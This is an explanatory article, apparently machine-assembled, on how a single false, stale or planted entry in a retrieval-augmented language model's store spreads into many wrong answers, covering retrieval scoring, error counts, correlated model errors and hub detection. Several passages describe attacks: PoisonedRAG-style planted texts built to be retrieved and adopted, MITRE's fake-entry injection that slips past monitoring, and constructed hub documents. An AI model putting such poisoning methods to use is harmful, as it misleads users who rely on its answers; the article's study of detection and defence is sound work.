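# How one bad entry in a stored record spreads through repeated reads and retrieval-augmented language models

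## How a language model reads from a store, and how a bad entry gets in

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. A search program first finds stored passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, the text the model responds to. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the products that work this way. Many companies run private versions on their own manuals and support files.

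The method depends on a store, which is any collection of entries that the model can look up when it answers. An entry is one unit that the search can return, such as a passage from a manual or a remembered fact about a user. A read happens each time the search returns an entry to the model or directly to a user. A bad write adds an entry that is false, damaged or out of date, whether by accident or on purpose. Because an entry written once may be read thousands of times, a single mistake can appear in thousands of answers.

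### One question, step by step

Suppose a shop gives customers 30 days to return goods for a refund, but its handbook lists 90 days because of a typo. The shop builds a RAG assistant that uses the handbook, and a customer asks how long she has to return a coat.

The system splits the handbook into passages before her question arrives. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that named the method, split a copy of Wikipedia into 100-word passages and got 21 million entries. A 20,000-word handbook split the same way gives 200. The system retrieves each passage separately. If the handbook's front page has a notice that the returns policy is under revision, that notice is in a different passage from the policy, and the model may never receive it.

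An encoder, which is a neural network trained for the purpose, then turns each passage into a vector: a list of several hundred numbers, arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system does this once per passage and keeps the result. When the question comes in, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system scores each passage $T_i$ in the store $D$ against the question $Q$. In the notation of Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, the score is

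$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))$$

where $f_Q$ is the question encoder, $f_T$ is the passage encoder, and Sim is usually the dot product of the two vectors or the cosine of the angle between them. The system keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores:

$$E_k(Q; D) = \mathrm{TopK}_{T_i \in D}\, S(Q, T_i)$$

The number $k$ is usually small; Lewis and colleagues trained their models with 5 or 10. If vectors had only three numbers each and the coat question's vector were (0.8, 0.6, 0), three invented handbook passages might score as follows by dot product.

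| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Customers may return goods for a refund within 90 days of delivery. | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Refunds reach the customer's card in five working days. | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 |
| Staff apply for parking permits in March. | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 |

With $k = 2$, the passages on returns and on card refunds go into the prompt and the parking passage stays behind. The model then writes the answer $A$ from the question and the selected passages:

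$$A = \mathrm{LLM}(Q, E_k(Q; D))$$

The customer reads that she has 90 days.

The score measures how closely a passage matches the question, and no term in these formulas depends on whether the passage is true. A corrected passage with "30" in place of "90" would have almost the same vector, so the error barely lowers the entry's ranking.

Working systems add refinements. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (Rathee, V and colleagues, 2025), a survey of retrieval methods, describes older retrievers that match exact words instead of vectors, a second step called re-ranking in which a stronger model reorders the candidates, and systems that search in several rounds, using earlier results to guide later searches. Re-ranking puts the most relevant passages first, which helps the wrong refund passage as much as it would help a correct one. Searching in several rounds gives a bad entry more than one chance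 to be retrieved.

### Where the method came from

Lewis and colleagues joined two existing parts: a retriever called DPR and BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets). Their generation step differed from the one above. For each retrieved passage $z$, the model computed how probable an answer $y$ was given the question $x$ and that passage, and the system added up the results, weighted by the retriever's score for each passage:

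$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \mathrm{top}\text{-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

This makes it easy to calculate how much a single entry affects the answer. If the refund passage has a retrieval weight of 0.7, and the model answers "90 days" with probability 0.9 when given that passage, the passage alone contributes 0.63 to the probability of the wrong answer. Systems that put all the passages into one prompt, such as those of Zou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, have no such sum. The model's behaviour is the only evidence of how it chooses between passages, or between a passage and what it learned in training.

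Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025) reviewed 128 highly cited studies in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They still took the 2020 design as the standard baseline, although the field had since expanded to repeated retrieval and graph-based stores. Lewis and colleagues considered it a strength that people can read and edit the store directly, but they also warned that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, will probably never be entirely factual.

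### Four kinds of store, and who can write to them

The handbook assistant reads from a document index, a set of files that an organisation has gathered and split. Employees and the software that imports the files both write to it. Practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) described source material scattered across many systems in PDFs, images and other formats, and said they had difficulty keeping different projects' documents apart. Such firms probably cannot always tell who wrote an entry or when. An index can also be a copy of a public source. Lewis and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Any error on a page when it was copied would stay in the index even if an editor corrected the page an hour later.

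When a model retrieves from web search, anyone who can publish online can add to its store. Zou and colleagues note that an attacker could post fake news, put up a website or edit Wikipedia. They cite an estimate, described as conservative in its source, that malicious edits could affect 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps. Its memory holds notes that outlast a single conversation, and the system usually writes these notes itself. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes memory systems that extract facts from a conversation, save each as a plain-text entry, and revise the entries when later conversations add new information. Reading works much as it does for a handbook. The system fetches the K most relevant fragments, according to *Human-inspired Perspectives* (2024), a survey of AI memory. Unlike a handbook entry,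 a memory entry can be saved without a person looking at it first.

An answer cache stores past questions with the answers the system gave. When a new question closely matches an old one, the system returns the old answer without running the model again, so a wrong answer to a common question gets read repeatedly. The software writes the entries, and any user whose question produces a new answer may add one without knowing it.

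### How the wrong number gets in

The simplest way for a bad entry to get in is a typing mistake. In *RAGStress*, a test of how damaged stores affect RAG systems, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) count data-entry mistakes among the faults that build up in real stores without an attacker. Other such faults include conflicts between document versions, scanning noise and old content that nobody removed.

The handbook's author may also have typed 30 correctly, and the software that read the PDF may have got it wrong. Stores built from scans and PDFs depend on optical character recognition (OCR), which turns page images into text. In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put 8,498 questions to RAG systems whose stores came from 8,561 page images, in fields from law to finance. Even the best OCR tool they tested left a performance gap of at least 14% against a store of human-checked text.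 Parsers have improved since. In *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best parser scores 90.1 out of 100 over 4,317 pages, though the company that built the benchmark also sells that parser. Quality measures that average over a whole page can miss the one error that matters to a reader. In one example from the ParseBench-2 tests, a commercial OCR tool output a table of percentages that was not on the page, and an older measure still gave the output 98.6, the same score as a faithful parse of that page.

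A bad entry may also have been true when somebody wrote it. Perhaps the shop did allow 90 days until last spring, then changed the policy and left the old handbook in the index. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for stale facts, describes outdated information as pervasive in knowledge bases and finds that it leads models to give wrong answers confidently. Such entries are hard to spot because nothing in the text looks wrong. To test this, *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used outdated documents written in the present tense, with no "archived" label, so that only the document's date showed it was outdated.

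A model can make the mistake itself when it writes to its own memory. Chen and colleagues give an example in which an assistant congratulates a user and mentions the support of her friends Linda and Mark. The user thanks it and names Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark. In another example, a user says a new fascination with parrots has made him rethink his old dislike of them, but the system records that he dislikes parrots. Across the systems they tested, errors accumulated as the software extracted and updated memories, and then carried over into answers. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) traces part of the problem to agents that treat whatever is in memory as accurate and never check it.

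The last route is a planted falsehood. Zou and colleagues imagine an attacker who writes an entry to make a system answer "Tim Cook" when somebody asks who runs OpenAI. Someone who plants a falsehood need not have a language model in mind. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) notes that PubMed, the widely used medical database, contains fraudulent publications, and that most RAG methods treat their sources as reliable without checking them. Whoever faked those papers was presumably trying to deceive journal editors, but a retriever will return them anyway.

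You often can't tell from an entry how it got there. "Within 90 days" looks the same whether it came from a typing mistake, a misread scan, last year's policy or an employee who deliberately changed it.

### False statements in the weights, and hidden instructions

A language model can be wrong about refund periods even with no store attached, because during training it absorbs statements from enormous amounts of text, and these end up spread across its weights. Lewis and colleagues call the weights "parametric memory" and the index "non-parametric memory". Mistakes in the index are easier to fix, because an administrator can find the handbook passage and change it. Researchers have techniques for editing weights, but none of them amounts to deleting a record. Chen and colleagues overstate this slightly when they write that nobody can explicitly access, update or delete what a model holds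 in its weights.

Lewis and colleagues separated the two kinds of memory by changing a model's index while keeping its weights the same. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the model who held each, first with a Wikipedia index from 2016 and then with one from 2018.

| | Right about the 2016 leaders | Right about the 2018 leaders |
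|---|---|---|
| 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

They offered this as proof that one can update a model by swapping its store. The test also measured the effect of a stale store, since with the older index the model named the leaders of 2018 correctly 4% of the time. Current models know far more from training than BART did, so the exact figures will not apply to them.

An attacker who poisons a store changes a model's answers without any retraining, as Lu and colleagues explain. Poisoning training data instead changes what the model learns, and the attacker must reach the data before training.

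A bad entry also differs from prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document, hoping the model will obey it. Zou and colleagues give the example of an instruction to output a certain answer when asked a certain question. The handbook passage instead supplies a false fact, and the model gives a wrong answer because it answers from the passages in its prompt, as it normally does. A filter that looks for commands will not flag the passage, because it contains none.

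*False RAG Entry Injection*, a page in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, describes text inside an ordinary entry that imitates a separate retrieved document, sometimes with its own title, author and date. The model then mistakes part of one entry for another search result. The term covers only this technique, not planted falsehoods in general. According to MITRE, placing the fake document inside another entry gets it past monitoring tools and prevents anyone from deleting it directly.

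### The two conditions for harm

Most errors in most stores probably do no harm. For a bad entry to produce a wrong answer, the system must retrieve it for a question on which its error matters, and the model must then adopt the error in its answer. Zou and colleagues derived these two requirements for deliberate attacks and called them the retrieval condition and the generation condition, but they also apply to honest mistakes. The retrieval rate, r, is the probability that the system retrieves a given entry for a given question. The adoption rate, a, is the probability that the answer repeats the entry's error, given that the system retrieved the entry.

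An entry can meet one condition and fail the other. Zou and colleagues describe an earlier attack that planted strings of random characters, tuned so that a retriever would return them for all sorts of questions. The strings reached the prompt but could not steer the model to a chosen answer. A text that only repeats the customer's question would likewise score very high on similarity but give the model no information for its answer. Conversely, the handbook's incorrect 90-day figure would not reach the prompt if it sat in a passage about warehouse shelving that was never retrieved for questions about returns.

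A model does not always adopt what it retrieves, either. On one standard question set, the original RAG model still answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably from its weights. But bad entries can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that benefits from its store. A small model tested by Yang and colleagues answered 42.3% of exam questions correctly without retrieval, 98.6% with a clean store, and about 27% when every entry it could retrieve gave a wrong answer.

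Attackers have to work to meet both conditions at once. Zou and colleagues build each planted text from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to state the false answer. The clerk who typed 90 instead of 30 met both conditions by accident. The passage matches questions about returns because it is about returns, and it reads as a company rule because only the number is wrong.

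## How many wrong answers one bad entry causes

For one question, the probability that the system retrieves the refund passage and the model repeats its typo is r × a, the retrieval rate times the adoption rate. Multiplying that by the number of times customers ask the question gives the expected number of wrong answers. If the entry bears on several types of question, the total is a sum over all of them:

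$$W = \sum_j n_j\, r_j\, a_j$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of type-$j$ questions customers ask while the bad entry is in the store, and $r_j$ and $a_j$ are the entry's retrieval and adoption rates for that type.

All the shop's figures below are invented. Suppose 200 customers a day ask how long they have to return something, nobody notices the typo for 30 days, r is 0.9 and a is 0.6. Customers then ask 6,000 times, the system retrieves the passage 5,400 times, and 3,240 customers get the wrong answer. Two other types of question might add to this total.

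| Question | Times asked in 30 days | r | a | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to return this? | 6,000 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3,240 |
| Can I still exchange a gift from two months ago? | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 300 |
| When will the refund reach my card? | 3,000 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The system retrieves the passage 2,400 times for the question about card refunds, but this causes no wrong answers because the answer does not depend on the length of the returns period. Counting reads alone would therefore overstate how many wrong answers the bad entry causes.

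### Subtracting the errors that would have happened anyway

The assistant would sometimes get the returns period wrong even with a perfect handbook. Let b be the probability of a wrong answer to the same question without the bad entry. The number of wrong answers due to the entry is then

$$W_{\text{excess}} = \sum_j n_j\, r_j\,(a_j - b_j)$$

With b at 0.05, the main question gives 5,400 × 0.55 = 2,970 wrong answers due to the typo. The other 270 would have gone wrong regardless. (This assumes that an answer which doesn't repeat the typo is correct. If some are wrong in other ways, a should be the total error rate with the entry in the prompt.)

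The value of b depends on what replaces the entry. In the exam test by Yang and colleagues, a store of wrong entries raised the error rate by about 72 percentage points compared with a clean store, but by only about 15 compared with no store. Correcting a bad entry may therefore prevent far more errors than deleting it and leaving the model to answer without it.

### Time to correction

If customers ask at a steady rate of λ questions a day and the shop takes T days to fix the passage, the formula for one type of question becomes

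$$W = \lambda\, T\, r\, a$$

The number of wrong answers is proportional to T, the time to correction. The typo causes 108 wrong answers a day, so the total is 324 if the fix comes after three days and 39,420 if it comes after a year. Halving T reduces the total as much as halving the retrieval rate or the adoption rate, and it is often easier.

The best measurements of how often a bad entry is read before it is corrected come from human readers. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) estimated how many times people viewed each version of each article between 2002 and 2006. It counted a version as damaged if an editor later restored an earlier one and left a comment that suggested a repair. About 5% of versions were damaged, but they received only 0.37% of page views. Editors repaired 42% of incidents within one estimated view.

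The 0.37% is a read-weighted error rate, the share of reads that return a bad entry:

$$E = \sum_i s_i\, x_i$$

where $s_i$ is entry i's share of all reads, and $x_i$ is 1 if the entry is bad and 0 if it is good. This is the rate that users experience. An administrator who checks a random sample of entries measures something else, and the two can differ by a factor of ten or more, as they did on Wikipedia.

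Some incidents also lasted for far more views than the average. The 2.1 million incidents led to 188 million damaged views, or about 90 each, but 11% of incidents lasted beyond 100 views and 0.06% beyond 10,000. In the worst case, somebody deleted the whole text of the article "Message", and people viewed the empty page 120,000 times over 35 hours before anyone restored it. Editors changed that article only about once every 19 days, and Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed an article and how often they edited it. Heavy reading therefore doesn't reliably lead to a quick repair, even where every reader has an edit button, which the shop's customers don't have.

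These figures apply only loosely to language models. Only 20% of the damage in a hand-checked sample was misinformation, and more than half was nonsense, which a model would probably not repeat as fact. The method also missed false statements that nobody had reverted before the data ended, which have the largest T.

### Does repeated reading raise the error rate?

A store multiplies correct entries just as much as bad ones. If 1% of entries are bad and the system reads good and bad ones equally often, then on average 1% of reads return a bad entry, whether the system reads each entry once or a million times. But repeated reading raises the number of wrong answers each bad entry causes, and it makes the total much less predictable.

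Suppose for simplicity that a system answers 1,000 questions, each entry has a 1% chance of being bad, and a bad entry always produces a wrong answer. If each question reads its own entry, the expected number of wrong answers is 10, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 3. If all the questions read the same entry, the expected number is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 99, because there is a 99% chance that every answer is right and a 1% chance that every answer is wrong.

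Most stores lie between these extremes, since some entries attract far more reads than others. For N questions, a probability q that an entry is bad, and entries that go bad independently of one another, the mean and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[W] = Nq, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(W) = N^2\, q(1-q) \sum_i s_i^2$$

The read shares $s_i$ drop out of the mean because they add up to 1. The variance still depends on how concentrated the reads are, because the squares of the shares add up to 1 only when one entry gets every read.

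| Arrangement of 1,000 questions | Sum of squared read shares | Standard deviation | Chance of no wrong answers | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 entries, one question each | 0.001 | 3 | 0.004% | practically none |
| 10 entries, 100 questions each | 0.1 | 31 | 90% | 10% |
| One entry with 500 questions, 500 entries with one each | 0.25 | 50 | 0.7% | 1% |
| One entry with all 1,000 | 1 | 99 | 99% | 1% |

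The effective number of entries is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of reads. If one entry takes half the reads, a store of 501 entries has the same spread as a store of four equally popular entries. Models sometimes ignore what they retrieve, which lowers the figures but still leaves a large difference between the two extremes. With an adoption rate of 0.6, the mean falls to 6, and the standard deviations at the extremes fall to about 2.4 and 60.

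Asking more questions does not average the problem away. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct answers when each of N answers is right with probability p and the average correlation between pairs is ρ:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With ρ at zero, the variance shrinks towards nothing as N grows. With any fixed positive ρ, it levels off at p(1 − p)ρ.

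Whether a wide spread is worse depends on who bears the loss. A shop can probably absorb ten mistaken refund promises a month more easily than a thousand in one bad month. But concentrated errors are easier to repair, because one edit to a popular passage fixes every later answer that relies on it, while ten errors in ten obscure passages must each be found separately. If the shop checks its most-read passages carefully, concentration may even help it.

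### When sharing a source lowers the average too

The claim that the average stays the same depends on each wrong answer doing its harm separately. This isn't the case when the people who rely on a shared source compete with one another. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

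If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the next name on the same list. With its own evaluator, it might find a good candidate whom the first ranking had put too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings err, an algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it whatever the other does. Yet even without a sudden failure of the algorithm, the two firms together can hire worse people than they would have with human evaluators.

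The size of the loss in practice is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound on it for one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem a grave risk to overall welfare. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Among the arrangements where language models ranked applicants, firms hired the best-rated applicants least reliably when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy apparently mattered more.

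The same simulation counted the applicants whom every firm turned away. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Independent random choices would have left about 0.3% without one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates, but an applicant given a mistaken low score at one firm would get it at other firms too.

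Refund questions involve no such competition. One customer's wrong date doesn't make another's worse, so for the shop the simple average holds.

### Five readers of one entry

To reduce errors, a company might run five assistants on every question and use the majority answer. If each assistant independently errs 10% of the time, at least three of the five are wrong in only 0.86% of cases. But if all five read the same bad passage and each independently adopts its error 90% of the time, the majority is wrong in 99.1% of cases.

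That comparison is a little unfair because the second figure assumes that the passage is bad. For a fairer one, suppose the passage is bad one time in nine and the assistants err only when it is. Each assistant still errs 10% of the time overall, but the majority errs 11% of the time, slightly more often than a single assistant. All five give the wrong answer in 6.6% of cases, compared with one case in 100,000 if their errors were independent.

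The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, holds that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a jury grows, provided that each juror is right more often than not and the jurors err independently. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), Dietrich and List point out that real jurors all see the same evidence. An innocent man's hair blown to the crime scene will mislead a thousand jurors as easily as twelve. They prove that as a jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because adding jurors only cancels out mistakes in reading the evidence.

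Majority voting can help against a bad entry if the adoption rate, a, is below one half, but it makes a wrong answer more likely if the rate is above one half. At a = 0.4, five readers give a wrong majority 32% of the time, and adding more readers brings this towards zero. At a = 0.6, five readers give a wrong majority 68% of the time and 101 readers about 98% of the time. A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) covers the general case: in a very large group, the probability of a wrong majority equals the probability that shared circumstances push each member's accuracy below one half.

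All of this assumes that the readers decide independently once they have the entry, which is optimistic if they are copies of one model. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to predict how individual people would vote and ran each prediction five times. Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. The extra runs made no statistically significant difference to the error rate.

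Using five different models also helps little if they all read the same passage. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes counting the smallest number of faults that could reach enough voters to decide the outcome. If three of five reviewers must approve an action and one stale data feed reaches three of them, that number is one. The paper proves that adding reviewers cannot raise the number while the threshold stays at three. By the same measure, a single model with separate sources is safer against bad evidence than several models with one source. The paper supports this with proofs and simulations, but includes no runs of real language models.

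Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested real models in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They gave five agents the same feed of true but misleadingly arranged posts, and a majority of the agents still accepted the unsupported rumour more than half the time.

### Different models make the same mistakes

Two models' answers are not independent, even when the models use separate sources. Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, where the models answered from what they had learned in training. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they checked how often the two had picked the same option.

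| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. This also makes the common practice of having one model grade another less reliable. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself.

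The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates the effect, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for how often other models give the same wrong answer to a question. But a tempting wrong option does the same damage to a majority vote whatever made it tempting. On the exam questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

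Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. They estimated how closely the errors matched on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (errors on the same cases). The median was 1.00 for repeated samples from one model, and the average was about 0.6 for openly available models from different families.

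They also give a formula for the error that remains in an infinitely large committee whose members are each right with probability p and share a correlation ρ:

$$\varepsilon^{\infty} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members who are right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives about 14%. An unlimited number of models would thus bring the error down from 20% to 14% and no further. A study of small models making rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), found a similar correlation of 0.59 and calculated that 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

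Studies disagree on whether it helps to choose models from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that agreement in errors was 2 to 7 percentage points higher between models from the same company. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after adjusting for ability and subject, and neither did *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. Any benefit is probably small compared with the correlation in errors across all the models.

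A passage shared by many questions is a further common cause of errors in their answers. The closest measurement is in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026), which tested whether one model's errors cluster across different questions. Ali detected no clustering when answers were drawn independently, but did detect it when all the questions in a run had the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A retrieved passage is also text that many questions share, so one might expect it to cause clustering too, though Ali did not test retrieval.

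Models can also misread good evidence in the same way. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a test of systems that settle bets on real events. Three models received the same sources on cuts to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. All three found the right figures but gave the same wrong answer, because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law.

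Nobody could have found that mistake by examining the votes. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves more generally that when agents all work from the same fixed representation of a case, no statistic computed from their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. Telling them apart requires a judgement from outside the group, so someone at the shop would have to ask whoever sets the returns policy whether the limit is 30 days or 90.

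## Why some entries are read far more than others

An entry is read often if people often ask the question it answers, or if it matches many different questions. The shop's returns passage is read often because customers ask about returns every day. Other passages are retrieved often because their vectors lie close to the vectors of many different questions, even if few customers care about their subject.

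### Popular questions

People ask language models the same things repeatedly. *MemBoost* (2026), a proposal for reusing models' earlier answers, notes that many requests in real deployments share a small set of recurring intents. Answer caches give a rough measure of this repetition, because a cache can answer a question only if somebody has already asked a similar one. The cache in *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) answered up to 68.8% of test queries. In *InstCache* (2024), an open-source cache called GPTCache reported matches for 22% and 18% of queries at two settings, but some of its matches paired questions that needed different answers. The share of queries a cache answers depends on the questions and on how loosely it matches them.

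Even a common pattern of popularity, Zipf's law, concentrates reads heavily on a few entries. Suppose each of the handbook's 200 passages answers one question, and customers ask the second most common question half as often as the most common, the third most common one-third as often, and so on. The top passage then gets 17% of all reads, and the top ten get half. The effective number of entries, as defined earlier, is about 21 instead of 200.

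### Passages that match many questions

Reads can be unequal even when every question is equally common. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured this with the k-occurrence count. For a store, it is the number of queries whose top k results include a given entry x:

$$N_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[x \in \mathrm{TopK}(q_j)\right]$$

Here M is the number of queries, and the bracket equals 1 if the entry is in the top k for query $q_j$ and 0 otherwise. (In the original paper, each data point serves as a query for the others.) An entry with an unusually high count is a hub.

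This example uses five questions and four handbook passages, with k = 2. Three passages cover returns, delivery and gift cards, and the fourth is an overview of customer services.

| Question | Best match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to return a coat? | Returns | Overview |
| Can I send back a sale item? | Returns | Overview |
| When will my order arrive? | Delivery | Overview |
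| Do you deliver abroad? | Delivery | Overview |
| Can I pay with a gift card? | Gift cards | Overview |

The overview has a count of 5, returns and delivery have 2 each, and gift cards have 1. The overview is never the best match, so with k = 1 its count would drop to zero. Because every search returns exactly k entries, the counts add up to k times the number of queries, which is 10 here. A hub's extra reads therefore leave fewer for everything else, and searches hardly ever return some entries in a large store.

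Radovanović and colleagues summarise how lopsided the counts are by their skewness:

$$S_{N_k} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(N_k - \mu)^3\right]}{\sigma^3}$$

where μ is the mean count and σ is the standard deviation. Symmetrical counts give zero, and a few very high counts give a large positive number. In the example the mean is 2.5, the standard deviation is 1.5 and the skewness is 0.89.

Radovanović and colleagues tested how the number of coordinates in a vector affects how often it is a near neighbour of others. They generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. They drew the coordinates either uniformly between 0 and 1 or from a normal distribution.

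| Numbers in each vector | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| 20 | 1.541 | 2.055 |
| 100 | 5.445 | 19.210 |

These hubs arise without anyone designing them, because a point near the middle of the data is closer, on average, to the other points than an outlying point is. In three dimensions this barely affects how often the point is a nearest neighbour, but in 100 dimensions the two are strongly related. Radovanović and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, the more central point's advantage keeps growing as dimensions are added, once there are enough of them. These results are for straight-line distance. With cosine similarity, which many retrievers use, the normally distributed data produced no such hubs, though the uniformly distributed data did.

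Real data usually fall into clusters, and hubs tend to sit near the cluster centres. Six of the paper's 50 real data sets were text collections, with skewness between 1.2 and 8.8. Those texts were represented by word counts, so the figures don't apply directly to vectors from a modern encoder.

### Checking documents before they enter the store

A study from June 2026 looked for hubs among such vectors. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, tested a check that scores each new document before the system can retrieve it. For every test query $q_j$, the check records $\tau_j$, the similarity score of the entry currently in k-th place. A new document d would enter that query's top k if it beat this score, so its hub score is the share of the M test queries on which it would do so:

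$$h(d) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\langle d, q_j \rangle > \tau_j\right]$$

Pathak and Sharma ran 5,571 test queries, with k set to 10, against 100,000 documents, mostly on finance and medicine. They set the threshold at 0.0007 of the test queries, or about four, so that the check would hold back 1% of a separate sample of harmless documents. They then repeated the test on 100,000 documents of general web and encyclopaedic text. They took natural hubs from the top 1% of documents by k-occurrence count.

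| Documents | Held back, finance and medicine | Held back, general text |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed hubs, any subject | 100% | 100% |
| Constructed hubs, one subject, main setting | 100% | 100% |
| Natural hubs | 86.2% | 93.6% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Random documents | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The check's perfect scores in the table are for constructed hubs that existed only as vectors. When the experimenters made hubs from actual text, the check caught 91% on average, and between 79% and 100% in individual runs. With one of the five encoders they tried, it caught only 58% of the single-subject hubs. It also missed some hubs aimed at COVID-19 research, a narrow subject with few test queries.

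The check adds only about 3% to the time needed to index a document. A more elaborate version that scored each topic separately was not reliably better.

The natural hubs were ordinary documents that happened to match many queries. Pathak and Sharma conclude that the score alone can't distinguish them from constructed hubs, and that someone also has to consider where a document came from. The difficulty comes partly from the low threshold. The median natural hub scored 0.0011, or about six test queries, and 99% of natural hubs scored below 0.003. The single-subject constructed hubs averaged 0.066 at the main setting, or about 370 queries. A higher threshold would probably let most natural hubs through and still stop the most powerful constructed ones, but it would also let in more of the weaker constructed ones.

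Being general doesn't make a document a hub, either. The 1,500 definitions and overviews scored no higher than random documents, so the overview in the five-question example is a convenient illustration rather than a typical case. A person can't easily guess a passage's count by reading it, so the count has to be measured.

### A popular entry may be perfectly correct

Like the similarity score, the hub score doesn't depend on whether a document is true. At a rate of 1.2%, running the check on the first store's own 100,000 documents would flag about 1,200, none of them planted by an attacker. Deleting them would remove much of the material that the system relies on most often. But an error in one of them would reach the model for an unusually wide range of questions, so the score is better used to choose which documents a person should proofread first.

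A low score doesn't make an entry safe to ignore. The hub score counts each test query once, however many people ask it. To estimate actual reads, one has to weight each query by $n_j$, the number of times people ask it:

$$\mathrm{reads}(x) = \sum_j n_j\, \mathbf{1}\left[x \in \mathrm{TopK}(q_j)\right]$$

Suppose customers ask the five questions in the table 600, 100, 200, 50 and 50 times. The returns and delivery passages have the same k-occurrence count, but the returns passage is read 700 times and the delivery passage 250 times. The overview is read 1,000 times. An error in it about the returns period would matter in only 700 of those reads, since the other questions are about delivery and gift cards.

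### Scanning a million web documents

An administrator can also look for hubs already in the store. In February 2026, Habler, Narajala and colleagues released a scanner for this, described in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*. It runs sample queries and counts how often each item comes up, giving more weight to high positions and close matches. It then measures how far each item's weighted count is from the median. The scanner also checks whether an item matches queries on many unrelated subjects, as an all-purpose hub would.

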